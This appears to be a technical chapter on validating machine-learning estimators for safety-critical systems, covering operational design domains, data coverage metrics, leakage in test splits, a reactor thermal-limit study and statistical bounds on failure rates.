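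In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) sort the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups: the surroundings (such as air temperature), the operation (such as altitude and speed) and the health of the system. The third group covers whether the component must still work with a failed sensor or worn parts. Without it, the ODD would describe only new equipment.

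The main example is a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound). A learned component handles the take-off part, which covers Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few take-off data from below sea level for training, so the model inside the component handles only altitudes of 0 feet and above. The component has to handle airfields below sea level in some other way.

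Kaakai and colleagues then classify individual data points by where they lie relative to the model's ODD.

| Class | Meaning | Example (Mach number, altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | 0.225, 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | 0.1, 0 ft |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits | 0.4, 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Limits that can't occur together | 0, 15,000 ft (no runway is that high) |
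| Outlier | Outside the ODD | 0.4, −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Outside, but a data error moves it inside | 0.35, 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside every range, but different because of a parameter nobody listed | 0.3, 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air |

A point's class depends on where the engineer set the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD), and that boundary may be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the component is meant for them too, a take-off at Mach 0.5 counts as an outlier only because the engineer set the limit too low. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse outliers recorded in service and correct the ODD where necessary.

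### Deriving an ODD from the record

If experts can't write the dependencies down, an engineer can try to read them off existing data. Christensen's team places a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded point. It equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions as

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)), multiplied over all recorded points,

and count a condition x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 10 per cent of recorded conditions held back for this purpose fall outside.

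The method was tested on simulated flights of two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one of which tells the pilot to climb or descend and the other to turn. The true operational design domain (ODD) was known for both. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions included in the ODD derived from the flights were inside the true one. But the derived ODD included only 59 per cent of the test conditions inside the true ODD for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one, because the simulated flights had never reached large parts of it. Half of the test conditions were small displacements of recorded points, so the flights probably covered an even smaller share of the whole ODD.

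The convex hull of the recorded points tends to include conditions outside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues excluded one region from the vertical system's ODD and tested whether each method would leave it out. The hull of the remaining points included 54.7 per cent of the conditions in the excluded region. Their own method included 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent when also given examples of excluded points.

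Any ODD derived this way describes only what has already happened. As Christensen's team acknowledge, it includes any unsafe conditions in the record and omits valid conditions missing from it. The motor that always ran at loads between 0.4 and 0.7 would get an ODD of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Its record would then cover the ODD almost completely, even if the operators planned to run it at other loads. A derived ODD therefore can't be used to measure the coverage of the record it came from, but it is useful for showing where an estimator has data and for finding mistakes in an ODD that experts wrote.

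The available data can also shape a written ODD. Cappi's group restricted theirs to clear daylight because their image source, Google Earth Studio, couldn't produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They have since added a flight simulator that can. Such a restriction raises coverage without adding images, which is legitimate as long as the system is used only in clear daylight.

### Completeness and representativeness

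Data are complete if they cover every relevant part of the ODD, and representative if conditions occur in the proportions expected in operation. The commercial jet's recordings are complete for an ODD that lists short, medium and long flights, but only 18 of the 352 flights are short, so the recordings are far from representative for a short-haul airline.

Conversely, a representative sample can miss part of the operating envelope. Suppose an airline takes off from a hot, high airport once in every 1,000 flights. A random sample of 500 flights is representative by design, but the chance that it contains no such take-off is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61 per cent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates inputs inside the ODD from inputs inside the training distribution, and a take-off from that airport could easily be inside the ODD but outside the training distribution.

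Test data with the wrong mix of cases distorts the measured error even if the estimator is unchanged. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent. Both testers could have got this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio.

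Weighting can't correct for a condition that is missing from the data, so gaps are harder to repair than wrong proportions. Random sampling is also a slow way to close gaps. If a condition occurs once in a million flights, an engineer needs about three million random flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. It is usually more efficient to test rare conditions deliberately and give them a small weight in the average.

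### Counting combinations

The most direct way to measure completeness is to divide each parameter's range into bins. Coverage is then the share of bin combinations that contain data. Six parameters, as in the landing example, with ten bins each give a million combinations.

Now suppose three of the parameters always follow the other three, as the motor's pump followed its load. The record can then cover at most 1,000 (10³) cells, however long it grows. An engineer who checks each parameter's range separately will find all 60 bins full and may conclude that nothing is missing.

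*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) defines an intermediate check, t-way coverage, as the share of valid combinations of t parameter values that appear in the data. With t = 2, this is pairwise coverage. The table gives the highest coverage the record could reach if the fourth parameter always equals the first, the fifth the second, and the sixth the third.

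| Parameters taken together | Possible combinations | Most the record can contain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,230 | 82% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 9,200 | 46% |
| 4 | 150,000 | 12,300 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Here the pairwise check exposes the problem, because three of the 15 parameter pairs contain only 10 of their 100 combinations. But it can miss dependencies among three or more parameters. If each of the three followers depended on two other parameters by a suitable rule, the record could contain all 1,500 pairwise combinations and still reach only 1,000 cells.

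Pairwise coverage is popular because it needs few tests. About 120 well-chosen tests cover every pair, whereas covering every cell takes at least a million. If the tests are random and all cells are equally likely, a million tests reach about 63 per cent of the cells, and reaching every cell takes about 14 million.

The evidence that combinatorial coverage predicts accuracy comes largely from classification. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used images of handwritten digits to show that it can help select difficult test sets, and training sets that make a model more robust. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that data with greater coverage produced a better model. Other researchers have criticised its use for neural networks. We also can't tell from results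 on digits how many parameters must combine to make a reactor estimator fail.

All these figures depend on bin width. The motor's record fills three of ten equal bins between zero and full load, so its coverage is 30 per cent, but with only two bins it would fill both and its coverage would be 100 per cent.

#### Distance and density

Other measures don't use a grid. One is the share of the ODD filled by spheres drawn around the data points. With a single parameter, the spheres are intervals. If the motor is measured at four loads, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, intervals with a radius of 0.05 fill 40 per cent of the range from zero to full load. With a radius of 0.2, they fill 70 per cent, but adding up their lengths without allowing for overlap would give 160 per cent.

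In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) mention both the sensitivity to the radius and the figures above 100 per cent when they summarise work by Hirschle and co-workers. Engineers can use physical knowledge to choose the radius. For the motor, with the earlier slope limit of 200 K per unit load, a radius of 0.05 leaves an uncertainty of 10 K beyond the edge of the record, which an engineer may be able to tolerate.

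The convex hull needs no radius, but it includes any holes in the data and is hard to compute with many parameters. Hirschle's group prefer density estimates, which smooth the data points into a surface that shows where data are sparse. These scale better, but they need a smoothing width, and repeated data can inflate the estimated density, for example when a reactor stays at one setting for a week. For a similar reason, Christensen and colleagues merged near-identical records before building their ODD.

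### The VerticalCAS coverage study

Stefani and co-workers at the German Aerospace Center applied cell counting to VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS gives advice instead of estimating a quantity, but coverage of its inputs is measured the same way. Their record had 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, which nobody had designed to achieve coverage.

They started by dividing the inputs into bins.

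| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own climb rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's climb rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine possible values | 9 |

Multiplied together, these make 55,296,000 cells. The team then reduced two inputs to a single bin each, because the other aircraft flew level in all the simulations and the previous advice doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. That left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells, a reduction of 99.7 per cent. The drawback is that a test with any one of the nine previous advices now counts as covering the cell for all nine.

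Next, they removed cells that could not lead to a collision. A near miss means that the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically, and the system's own aircraft can change altitude by at most 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, a conflict is therefore possible only if the difference in altitude, in feet, is no more than

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ).

Ten seconds before closest approach, for example, the limit is 633 feet. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole altitude range remains relevant. A second rule removed encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules left 76,416 cells, 60.2 per cent fewer than before.

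Finally, they counted a cell as covered if at least one data point fell inside it.

| | Cells | Covered | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the two rules | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the two rules | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The method treats coverage as sufficient only when the ratio reaches 1. Until then, it lists the empty cells, of which there were 74,415 here. Engineers translate these back into altitudes, climb rates and times, simulate the missing encounters and count again. The list is more useful than the percentage because engineers can use it to decide which encounters to simulate next. The count also shows that a large record can leave most cells empty, since 1.97 million rows filled only 6,455.

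The two rules removed 4,454 of those 6,455 cells. The simulated aircraft evidently flew through them, so the system would meet such conditions in service too. Stefani and colleagues maintain that the rules discard no safety-relevant combination. That is reasonable for the encounters as they stand, but bad advice could steer two separating aircraft back towards each other. Their method allows engineers to test less critical combinations sparsely instead of excluding them, which seems safer here.

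Both rules follow from the geometry of flight. If no such law is available, an engineer can estimate dependencies from data and remove combinations that look very improbable, provided the regulator accepts this. Stefani's team warn against mistaking correlation for causation here. For example, an engineer relying on the motor's record would conclude that a load of 0.7 never occurs with a pump speed of 0.4, and would remove the combination that the new controller uses.

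### Adding proportions to the count

The follow-up paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (August, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), describes a method for checking data for both completeness and representativeness. Engineers first compare each parameter's distribution with a target distribution and add data until the two match well enough. They check combinations of parameter values only after this step, because the added data also change which combinations are present.

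The target distribution should come from real operating data. Failing that, engineers use simulations, then physical reasoning, and finally expert judgement. The case study had to rely mostly on physical reasoning and expert judgement. For example, it assumed that climb rates are normally distributed and that times to closest approach are uniformly distributed.

To compare the distributions, the team first tried the chi-squared test, a standard test of whether data fit a target. With so many rows, it rejected even the times to closest approach, which were almost perfectly uniform. They replaced it with two measures of how large the difference is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

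D = Σ P · log(P/Q), summed over the bins,

where P is the share of data that the target puts in a bin and Q is the share actually there. It is zero for a perfect match and becomes large if the record has little or nothing where the target expects data. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), where χ² is the statistic from the rejected test and n is the number of rows.

| VerticalCAS input | Bins with data | D | Rating by D | V | Rating by V |
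|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | Fail | 0.17 | Good |
| Own climb rate | 64.35% | 1.55 | Fail | 0.24 | Moderate |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | Excellent | 0.001 | Excellent |

The altitude data reached nearly 90 per cent of the bins, but most rows lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target spread towards 2,800 feet on either side. Under the proposed rule, a parameter passes only if it has data in every bin and scores well enough on both measures, and altitude meets neither condition.

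The "good" rating for altitude looks like an artefact. By the formula above, a V of 0.17 would mean that at most 8 per cent of the rows would have to move for the data to match the target, which is hard to believe when the data are so concentrated around zero. The formula leaves out a further division by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins), which the paper mentions in its discussion. If the published values include that division, the formula alone would give about 1.7 for altitude, and the team count 0.4 or more as a failure.

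The target distribution may also be wrong. Stefani and colleagues concede that realistic encounters cluster around small altitude differences, so the record may be closer to real flying than the broad distribution they assumed. They propose replacing such assumptions with surveillance data.

The comparison treats one parameter at a time, so it can't detect parameters that move together. For example, motor load and pump speed could each match their targets perfectly even if the two were equal in every row. The team leave such cases to the second stage, which checks combinations of parameters.

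The aviation regulator EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace had already tried similar checks on a learned estimator of remaining useful life in *IPC Project ForMuLA*. According to Stefani's group, the project compared the lengths of flight phases with normal distributions written into the ODD and found that the chi-squared test could reject data that visibly matched. To check the data's completeness, the project sorted it by mission type and operating environment and judged the result by eye.

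### Errors inside covered cells

An estimator may still make large errors in a covered cell. If the motor's load range is split into two bins, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, both contain data, so coverage is 100 per cent. Yet in the second bin, the straight-line estimate is wrong by at most 1.5 K at the loads in the record, but by 19.5 K at full load. Narrower bins reduce this risk but increase the number of cells. Halving every bin width in the VerticalCAS study would raise the number from 192,000 to more than 1.5 million.

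One successful test is also weak evidence about the rest of its cell. By the same arithmetic as for the battery cells tested at 35 °C, an engineer needs 59 successful random tests in a cell to be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of its conditions lead to unacceptable errors. For 76,416 cells, that is about 4.5 million tests. Stefani and co-workers state that meeting their one-point rule shows only that somebody tested a region, and that the system may still behave wrongly there.

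Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to relying on any cells that people define. People describe operating conditions by weather, road layout and the like, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers, so two conditions in the same human category can be very different for the network. They expect testing against the human description to give false confidence, and would rather investigate where the model itself works, though they aren't sure how feasible that is. Their examples come from image recognition. The objection has less force for an estimator whose inputs are the same temperatures and speeds listed in the ODD, but it still applies if the estimator uses a long history of readings that the ODD summarises in a few averages.

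### Parameters that nobody listed

Every measure of coverage considers only the parameters listed in the ODD. Suppose an estimator's error depends on the age of the equipment, which falls into ten classes, and all the recorded data come from one class. If the ODD doesn't list age, coverage can reach 100 per cent even though the record contains at most a tenth of the combinations that matter. A second unlisted parameter of the same kind would reduce that to at most a hundredth. Smaller bins or more data from the same equipment would not reveal the gap. Neither would hulls, spheres or density estimates, because they all use the same list of parameters.

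Kaakai and colleagues call these cases novelties. In their example, the model responds at Mach 0.3 as it should at Mach 0.225, because the correct response also depends on air temperature, which isn't in the ODD. They point out that checking the inputs in service may not detect a novelty, since every parameter in the ODD looks normal. Sometimes the consequences are visible, for example if the output falls outside its plausible range. Otherwise, engineers have to find the missing parameter through testing, a review of the ODD or an analysis of data from service.

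Comparing data from different sources can hint at a parameter missing from the description of the operating envelope. Cappi and colleagues found that the runway appeared slightly further to the bottom right in real landing footage than in their synthetic images. They attributed this to the position of the cameras in the cockpits, which none of the six parameters in their table describes.

A second kind of coverage measure checks how much of the recorded data fits the description of the envelope. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and co-workers devised for automated driving. One gives the share of the ODD that recorded driving covers, and the other gives the share of recorded driving that fits the listed scenario categories. If the second share is low, the list leaves out things that happen on the road. But this check works only if the recordings capture whatever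 is missing, and a record of load and pump speed doesn't show that the motor's cooling channel has narrowed.

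## What can tests on past cycles show?

A coverage figure describes where the data lie, but not how large the estimator's errors are there. To measure the errors, an engineer withholds part of the record from training and compares the estimates for that part with the recorded targets. The measured errors depend heavily on which part is withheld.

### Four ways to hold data out

| Held out | What training and test data still share | What the measured error describes |
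|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Cycles, machines and conditions | Filling gaps in cycles already recorded |
| Whole cycles | Usually the machine and most conditions | Another cycle like the recorded ones |
| The latest cycles | Usually the machine | The next few cycles, if change continues at its past pace |
| A whole operating condition | Often the machine | One particular change of condition |

Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026) say that apparent performance in battery research depends mostly on how the data are split into training and test sets. *BatteryLake*, their collection of battery ageing data, includes a benchmark that requires every experiment to state whether it holds out random cycles, late cycles or whole cells. They label the random option optimistic.

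Some ways of holding out a condition are more thorough than others. *Early-Cycle Internal Impedance Enables ML-Based Battery Cycle Life Predictions Across Manufacturers* (2024) uses groups of three cells, each group with a different combination of manufacturer, temperature and voltage range. If a test leaves out only one group, the training data may still include other manufacturers' cells that ran at the same temperature and voltage range. The paper therefore also runs one test that leaves out every cell from one combination of temperature and voltage range, and another that leaves out every cell from one manufacturer.

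Some tests change several things at once. In *Joint Remaining Useful Life Prediction and Capacity Estimation of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), the training cells come from batches dated May and June 2017, and the 40 test cells come from a batch dated April 2018 with a different charging protocol. A new batch and a new protocol may also arrive together in real use, but the test can't show which one caused an error.

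### How near-copies leak into training

A motor magnet's temperature hardly changes in half a second. If an engineer randomly holds out 30 per cent of rows recorded at that interval, 91 per cent of the held-out rows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. An estimator can then score well by reproducing the neighbour's temperature, a problem usually called data leakage.

Estimators that take a window of recent rows as input make the problem worse, because two windows of 30 rows that start one row apart share 29 of them. Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, found that careless splitting could raise a fault classifier's reported accuracy to 99.9 per cent when its genuine accuracy was between 20 and 60 per cent. They recommend cutting the record into long blocks, assigning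 whole blocks to training or test, and only then forming windows. This removes the overlap, but blocks from the same bearing can still appear in both the training and test sets.

Rows from one cycle or one machine often share an offset, so a test on random rows can understate the error on new cycles. Suppose the offset varies between cycles with a standard deviation of 3 K, and rows scatter around it by 1 K. If the inputs contain anything that identifies the cycle, an estimator tested on random rows can learn each offset from training rows in the same cycle, and its error will be about 1 K. It has no such rows for a new cycle, so its error there will be at least √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 K. More rows from the old cycles would not reduce this error.

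In *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation*, Le and Nguyen (2026) measured the effect using data from four NASA battery cells, all cycled at room temperature with the same charging protocol. Each of the 623 rows in their dataset summarises one charge. They tested four kinds of model by holding out random rows, then by holding out one whole battery at a time. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points of battery health.

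| Model | Random rows | Whole battery | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.12 | 5.08 | 140% |
| XGBoost | 2.22 | 4.65 | 110% |
| CatBoost | 2.23 | 5.07 | 127% |
| LightGBM | 2.30 | 4.63 | 101% |
| Average | 2.22 | 4.86 | 119% |

The best model on random rows was the worst on a new battery, and vice versa, although the differences between models were small. On one battery, the estimates had an average offset of 2.6 points and a scatter of 2.3 points around it, so the offset accounted for more than half of the squared error.

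Each row here is a complete charging cycle, so the random test held out whole cycles. It still overestimated accuracy because a battery ages so slowly that cycle 80 closely resembles cycles 79 and 81. Holding out single cycles is a fair test only when neighbouring cycles differ substantially.

An operator may only want to follow the same battery as it gets older. Holding out the latest cycles is then the relevant test, and Le and Nguyen report from a preliminary analysis that their models failed it, with errors larger than those from always guessing the late cycles' average health. (Late cycles tend to cover a narrow range of health, so that average is a fairly good guess.)

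Leakage may not explain the whole 119 per cent increase, because holding out a battery also left only three to train on instead of four. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in their work on bearing faults, *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*. They trained a model once and tested it both on new samples from the training bearings and on samples from other bearings.

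They first did this with simulated data. Each bearing had three features that indicated a fault and one that only identified the bearing. A classifier that uses only the fault features can be at most 90.3 per cent accurate. Measured accuracy on samples from the training bearings was higher, which is possible only if the classifier uses the bearings' identities. Logistic regression also looked better than a small decision tree in that test, but the tree was better on new bearings once the training data included at least four bearings.

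The same problem can spoil a test that holds out an operating condition. If the same bearings supply both the low-load training data and the high-load test data, the model can still rely on their individual signatures. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers on bearing faults from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. All but one reported accuracies above 97 per cent. In earlier studies that switched to holding out whole bearings, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Testing how an estimator will do on a new machine in a new condition therefore requires holding out both at the same time.

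### The thermal-limit study

The reactor work of Tunga and colleagues is a good example of a leave-one-cycle-out test on industrial data. A boiling-water reactor has thermal limits that protect the metal tubes around its fuel. One of them caps the heat that a rod may produce per unit of length. The operator tracks

highest actual heat output per unit length ÷ permitted heat output per unit length

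at each point of a three-dimensional grid through the core. The largest value in the grid is the limiting value, and the reactor reaches its limit when that value is 1.

The plant calculates this ratio in two ways. The offline calculation uses only a simulation of the core. The online calculation adjusts the simulated power distribution with readings from neutron detectors inside the core, which makes it more accurate. Planners have only the offline values when they design the next fuel cycle. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* gives an idea of how much the detectors contribute. Its models estimated one detector's reading with an average error of 1.1 per cent when they used the other detectors' readings, and 3.0 per cent when they used only core projections.

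The gap between the offline and online values changes during a cycle and varies unpredictably from one cycle to the next, so planners add margin to cover it.

Tunga and colleagues trained a convolutional network to correct the offline values. It predicts the online grid of ratios from the offline grid and the offline power distribution. They had data from 11 fuel cycles of one reactor, and they held out each of the five latest cycles in turn, using the other ten to train the network and choose its final version. The table gives the errors in the limiting value as a percentage of the limit.

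| Test cycle | Mean error, uncorrected | Mean error, corrected | Largest error, uncorrected | Largest error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.44 | 0.95 | 7.37 | 3.63 |
| B | 2.88 | 0.99 | 7.39 | 3.72 |
| C | 3.93 | 1.03 | 8.81 | 4.48 |
| D | 5.14 | 1.61 | 9.17 | 3.41 |
| E | 4.45 | 0.81 | 8.05 | 4.01 |

The mean error fell by 72 per cent on average, but the largest error in a cycle fell by only 52 per cent. The largest error matters more for setting a margin. A planner who cut an 8 per cent margin by 72 per cent would keep 2.2 per cent, but the corrected value was off by more than that at some point in all five cycles. The mean is a poor guide to the largest error. Cycle D had the highest mean error after correction but the lowest maximum, while Cycle E had the lowest mean and the second-highest maximum. All these errors are absolute, so the table doesn't show how often the network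 overstated the distance to the limit, which is the more harmful mistake.

#### How good was the test?

The team was right to hold out whole cycles. They write that they preferred this to a random split because a useful model has to work on future cycles.

However, the network was trained on every cycle except the one it was tested on. Except when tested on the newest cycle, it therefore learned partly from later cycles, whose data a planner could not have had. Refuelling replaces only part of the core, so the next cycle contains some of the same fuel. A stricter test would train on the six oldest cycles and test on the seventh, then train on seven and test on the eighth, and so on. For the test on Cycle A, the network would then have trained on six cycles instead of ten.

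This objection does not apply to Cycle E, which was the newest. The mean error fell most there, by 82 per cent, which is some evidence that later cycles were not the main reason for the good results. But Cycle E was still running at the time of the experiments, so nobody knew how the network would perform in the rest of the cycle, and the largest error for that cycle could still have grown.

The paper does not say whether the offline inputs came from the original plans or from later calculations with the rod positions and coolant flows the plant actually used. If they came from later calculations, the test left out any error caused by departing from the plan. The team also tried several sets of inputs and kept the best, but the paper does not say which data they used to choose it. If they used the five test cycles, the published errors are slightly too low.

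The study compares the network's results only with uncorrected ones. Subtracting the average gap seen in earlier cycles would be a much simpler correction, and testing it would show how much of the improvement needed a neural network.

All the data come from one reactor, so the study can't show how well a network trained there would work at another. All three researchers work for Blue Wave AI Labs, which has already sold a variant of the model for commercial use. That is no reason to doubt the figures, but an independent check would be useful. The plant could store the network's predictions before a fuel cycle starts, and someone independent could compare them with the online values two years later.

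### What failure-free cycles prove

Mean errors say little about how often an estimator will be badly wrong. For that, the engineer fixes a tolerance in advance and counts a cycle as a failure if the error ever exceeds it. Suppose each cycle independently has the same chance p of failing. The chance that n cycles all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

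(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean cycles | Upper bound on the chance of failure per cycle | Operating time at two years per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 10 years |
| 11 | 24% | 22 years |
| 59 | 5% | 118 years |
| 299 | 1% | 598 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 5,990 years |

With a tolerance of 5 per cent of the limit, the corrected values in the thermal-limit study passed in all five cycles and the uncorrected ones failed in all five, so the network clearly helped. But passing all five cycles is still compatible with failing in nearly half of all future cycles. The evidence is a little weaker still because one cycle was incomplete and the tolerance was chosen after the results were known.

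If the next cycle is no different in kind from the five tested ones, each of the six is equally likely to have the largest maximum error. The next cycle therefore has a one in six chance of exceeding the largest error in the tests, 4.48 per cent in Cycle C. This calculation does not depend on a choice of tolerance.

One failure in 11 cycles raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 24 to 36 per cent. With one failure, it takes about 4,700 cycles to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

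A large fleet of electric cars completes 2,995 charges quickly, but those charges are not independent. If 30 cars each charge 100 times, and failures within a car have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for clustered data divides the total of 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The charges are then roughly equivalent to 59 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. A cold winter affects all the cars at once, which reduces the equivalent number further.

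### Very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

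Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to confirm by testing that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. At that rate, one copy would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate.

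They then consider two ways around this. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program in an experiment they cite, the extrapolation implies that developers would have to remove 23 faults before the program is good enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

The other idea is to run several separately written programs and let them vote, which works best if they fail independently. If three programs each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program, Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than if the versions had failed independently. Testers therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which again takes too long. Estimators trained on the same record are even less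 likely to fail independently, as the ten identical refits of the motor's straight line showed.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Learned estimators seem to qualify, because a computer can run one on years of recorded data in minutes. However, a test also needs the correct answer for each input, and rerunning the same 11 fuel cycles adds no data from another cycle.

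#### Starting from prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which states how probable each failure rate seemed before the tests, and updates it with the results. With their standard form of prior, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior. Someone who knows nothing beforehand has a = 1 and b = 0, and the chance becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, there is then an even chance of surviving 1,000 more. Being able to expect a billion hours with even odds would take a billion clean hours.

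When a = 1, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours, so b acts like failure-free hours credited before the test. An engineer who needs an even chance of surviving a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must start with b = 999,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

When counting cycles instead of hours, the chance that the next cycle is clean after n clean cycles is (n + 1)/(n + 2) if nothing was known beforehand. This is 86 per cent after five clean cycles and 92 per cent after 11. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula to development methods that have always succeeded so far.

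Engineers usually know something beforehand that can help them bound the chance of failure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines which claims an expert's uncertain judgement can safely support. Suppose an engineer has good reasons to be 90 per cent sure that an estimator fails in at most 1 in 1,000 cycles, but claims nothing about how often it fails otherwise. In the worst case, there is a 10 per cent chance that the estimator fails in every cycle, so the overall chance of failure in any given cycle is about 10.1 per cent.

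Now 11 clean cycles arrive. An estimator that always fails is ruled out, and one that fails often has become unlikely. If the unexplained 10 per cent lies at a failure rate q, the chance that the next cycle fails is

(0.9 · 0.001 · 0.999¹¹ + 0.1 · q(1 − q)¹¹) / (0.9 · 0.999¹¹ + 0.1 · (1 − q)¹¹).

This reaches its maximum of 0.44 per cent when q is about 0.09. Without prior knowledge, the same 11 cycles give 7.7 per cent. If the engineer was initially only 50 per cent sure, the worst case is 2.5 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the prior evidence.

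Prior evidence could come from physical limits on how fast the target can change, or from the same estimator's record at other plants. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such evidence is often strong enough for software, because there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, and small changes in input can produce completely different behaviour. The case may be easier to make for an estimator of a physical quantity such as motor temperature, which usually changes smoothly with load. But the engineer still has to check that the network's output is as smooth as the motor's temperature.

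Evidence about system design can also help. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's architecture can reduce the calculation of failure risk to simple arithmetic. Suppose a learned estimator fails dangerously in 1 cycle in 1,000, and a much simpler backup has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any fault at all. If these two possibilities are independent, the chance that both fail in a given cycle is at most 1 in 100,000. The engineer can reach this figure without observing 100,000 cycles, but needs convincing evidence for the 1 in 100. A faulty sensor that feeds both the estimator and the backup would invalidate the calculation.

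Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. The difficulty is greatest for flight controls. A fuel-cycle planning tool, whose errors online monitoring should catch, may only need a failure rate below 1 in 20, which 59 cycles without a failure could show.

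### When the next cycle is different

All these calculations, with or without a prior, assume that future cycles resemble the tested ones. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, make this an explicit condition of the certification scheme they describe for the inspection company TÜV Austria. The developer must define the intended domain of use statistically, and the test data must be independent samples from that domain. The paper lists leaked test data and inadequate domain definitions among the common faults its authors have found in audits.

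The effect of breaking the assumption is easy to calculate. If a share s of future cycles is of a kind the tests did not include, then

overall chance of failure = (1 − s) · p(familiar) + s · p(new).

Clean tests put an upper bound only on p(familiar). Suppose 2,995 clean cycles have put that bound at 0.1 per cent, but one future cycle in 50 will use a new fuel design. Since p(new) could be as high as 1, the overall bound is 2.1 per cent, about 20 times the bound on p(familiar).

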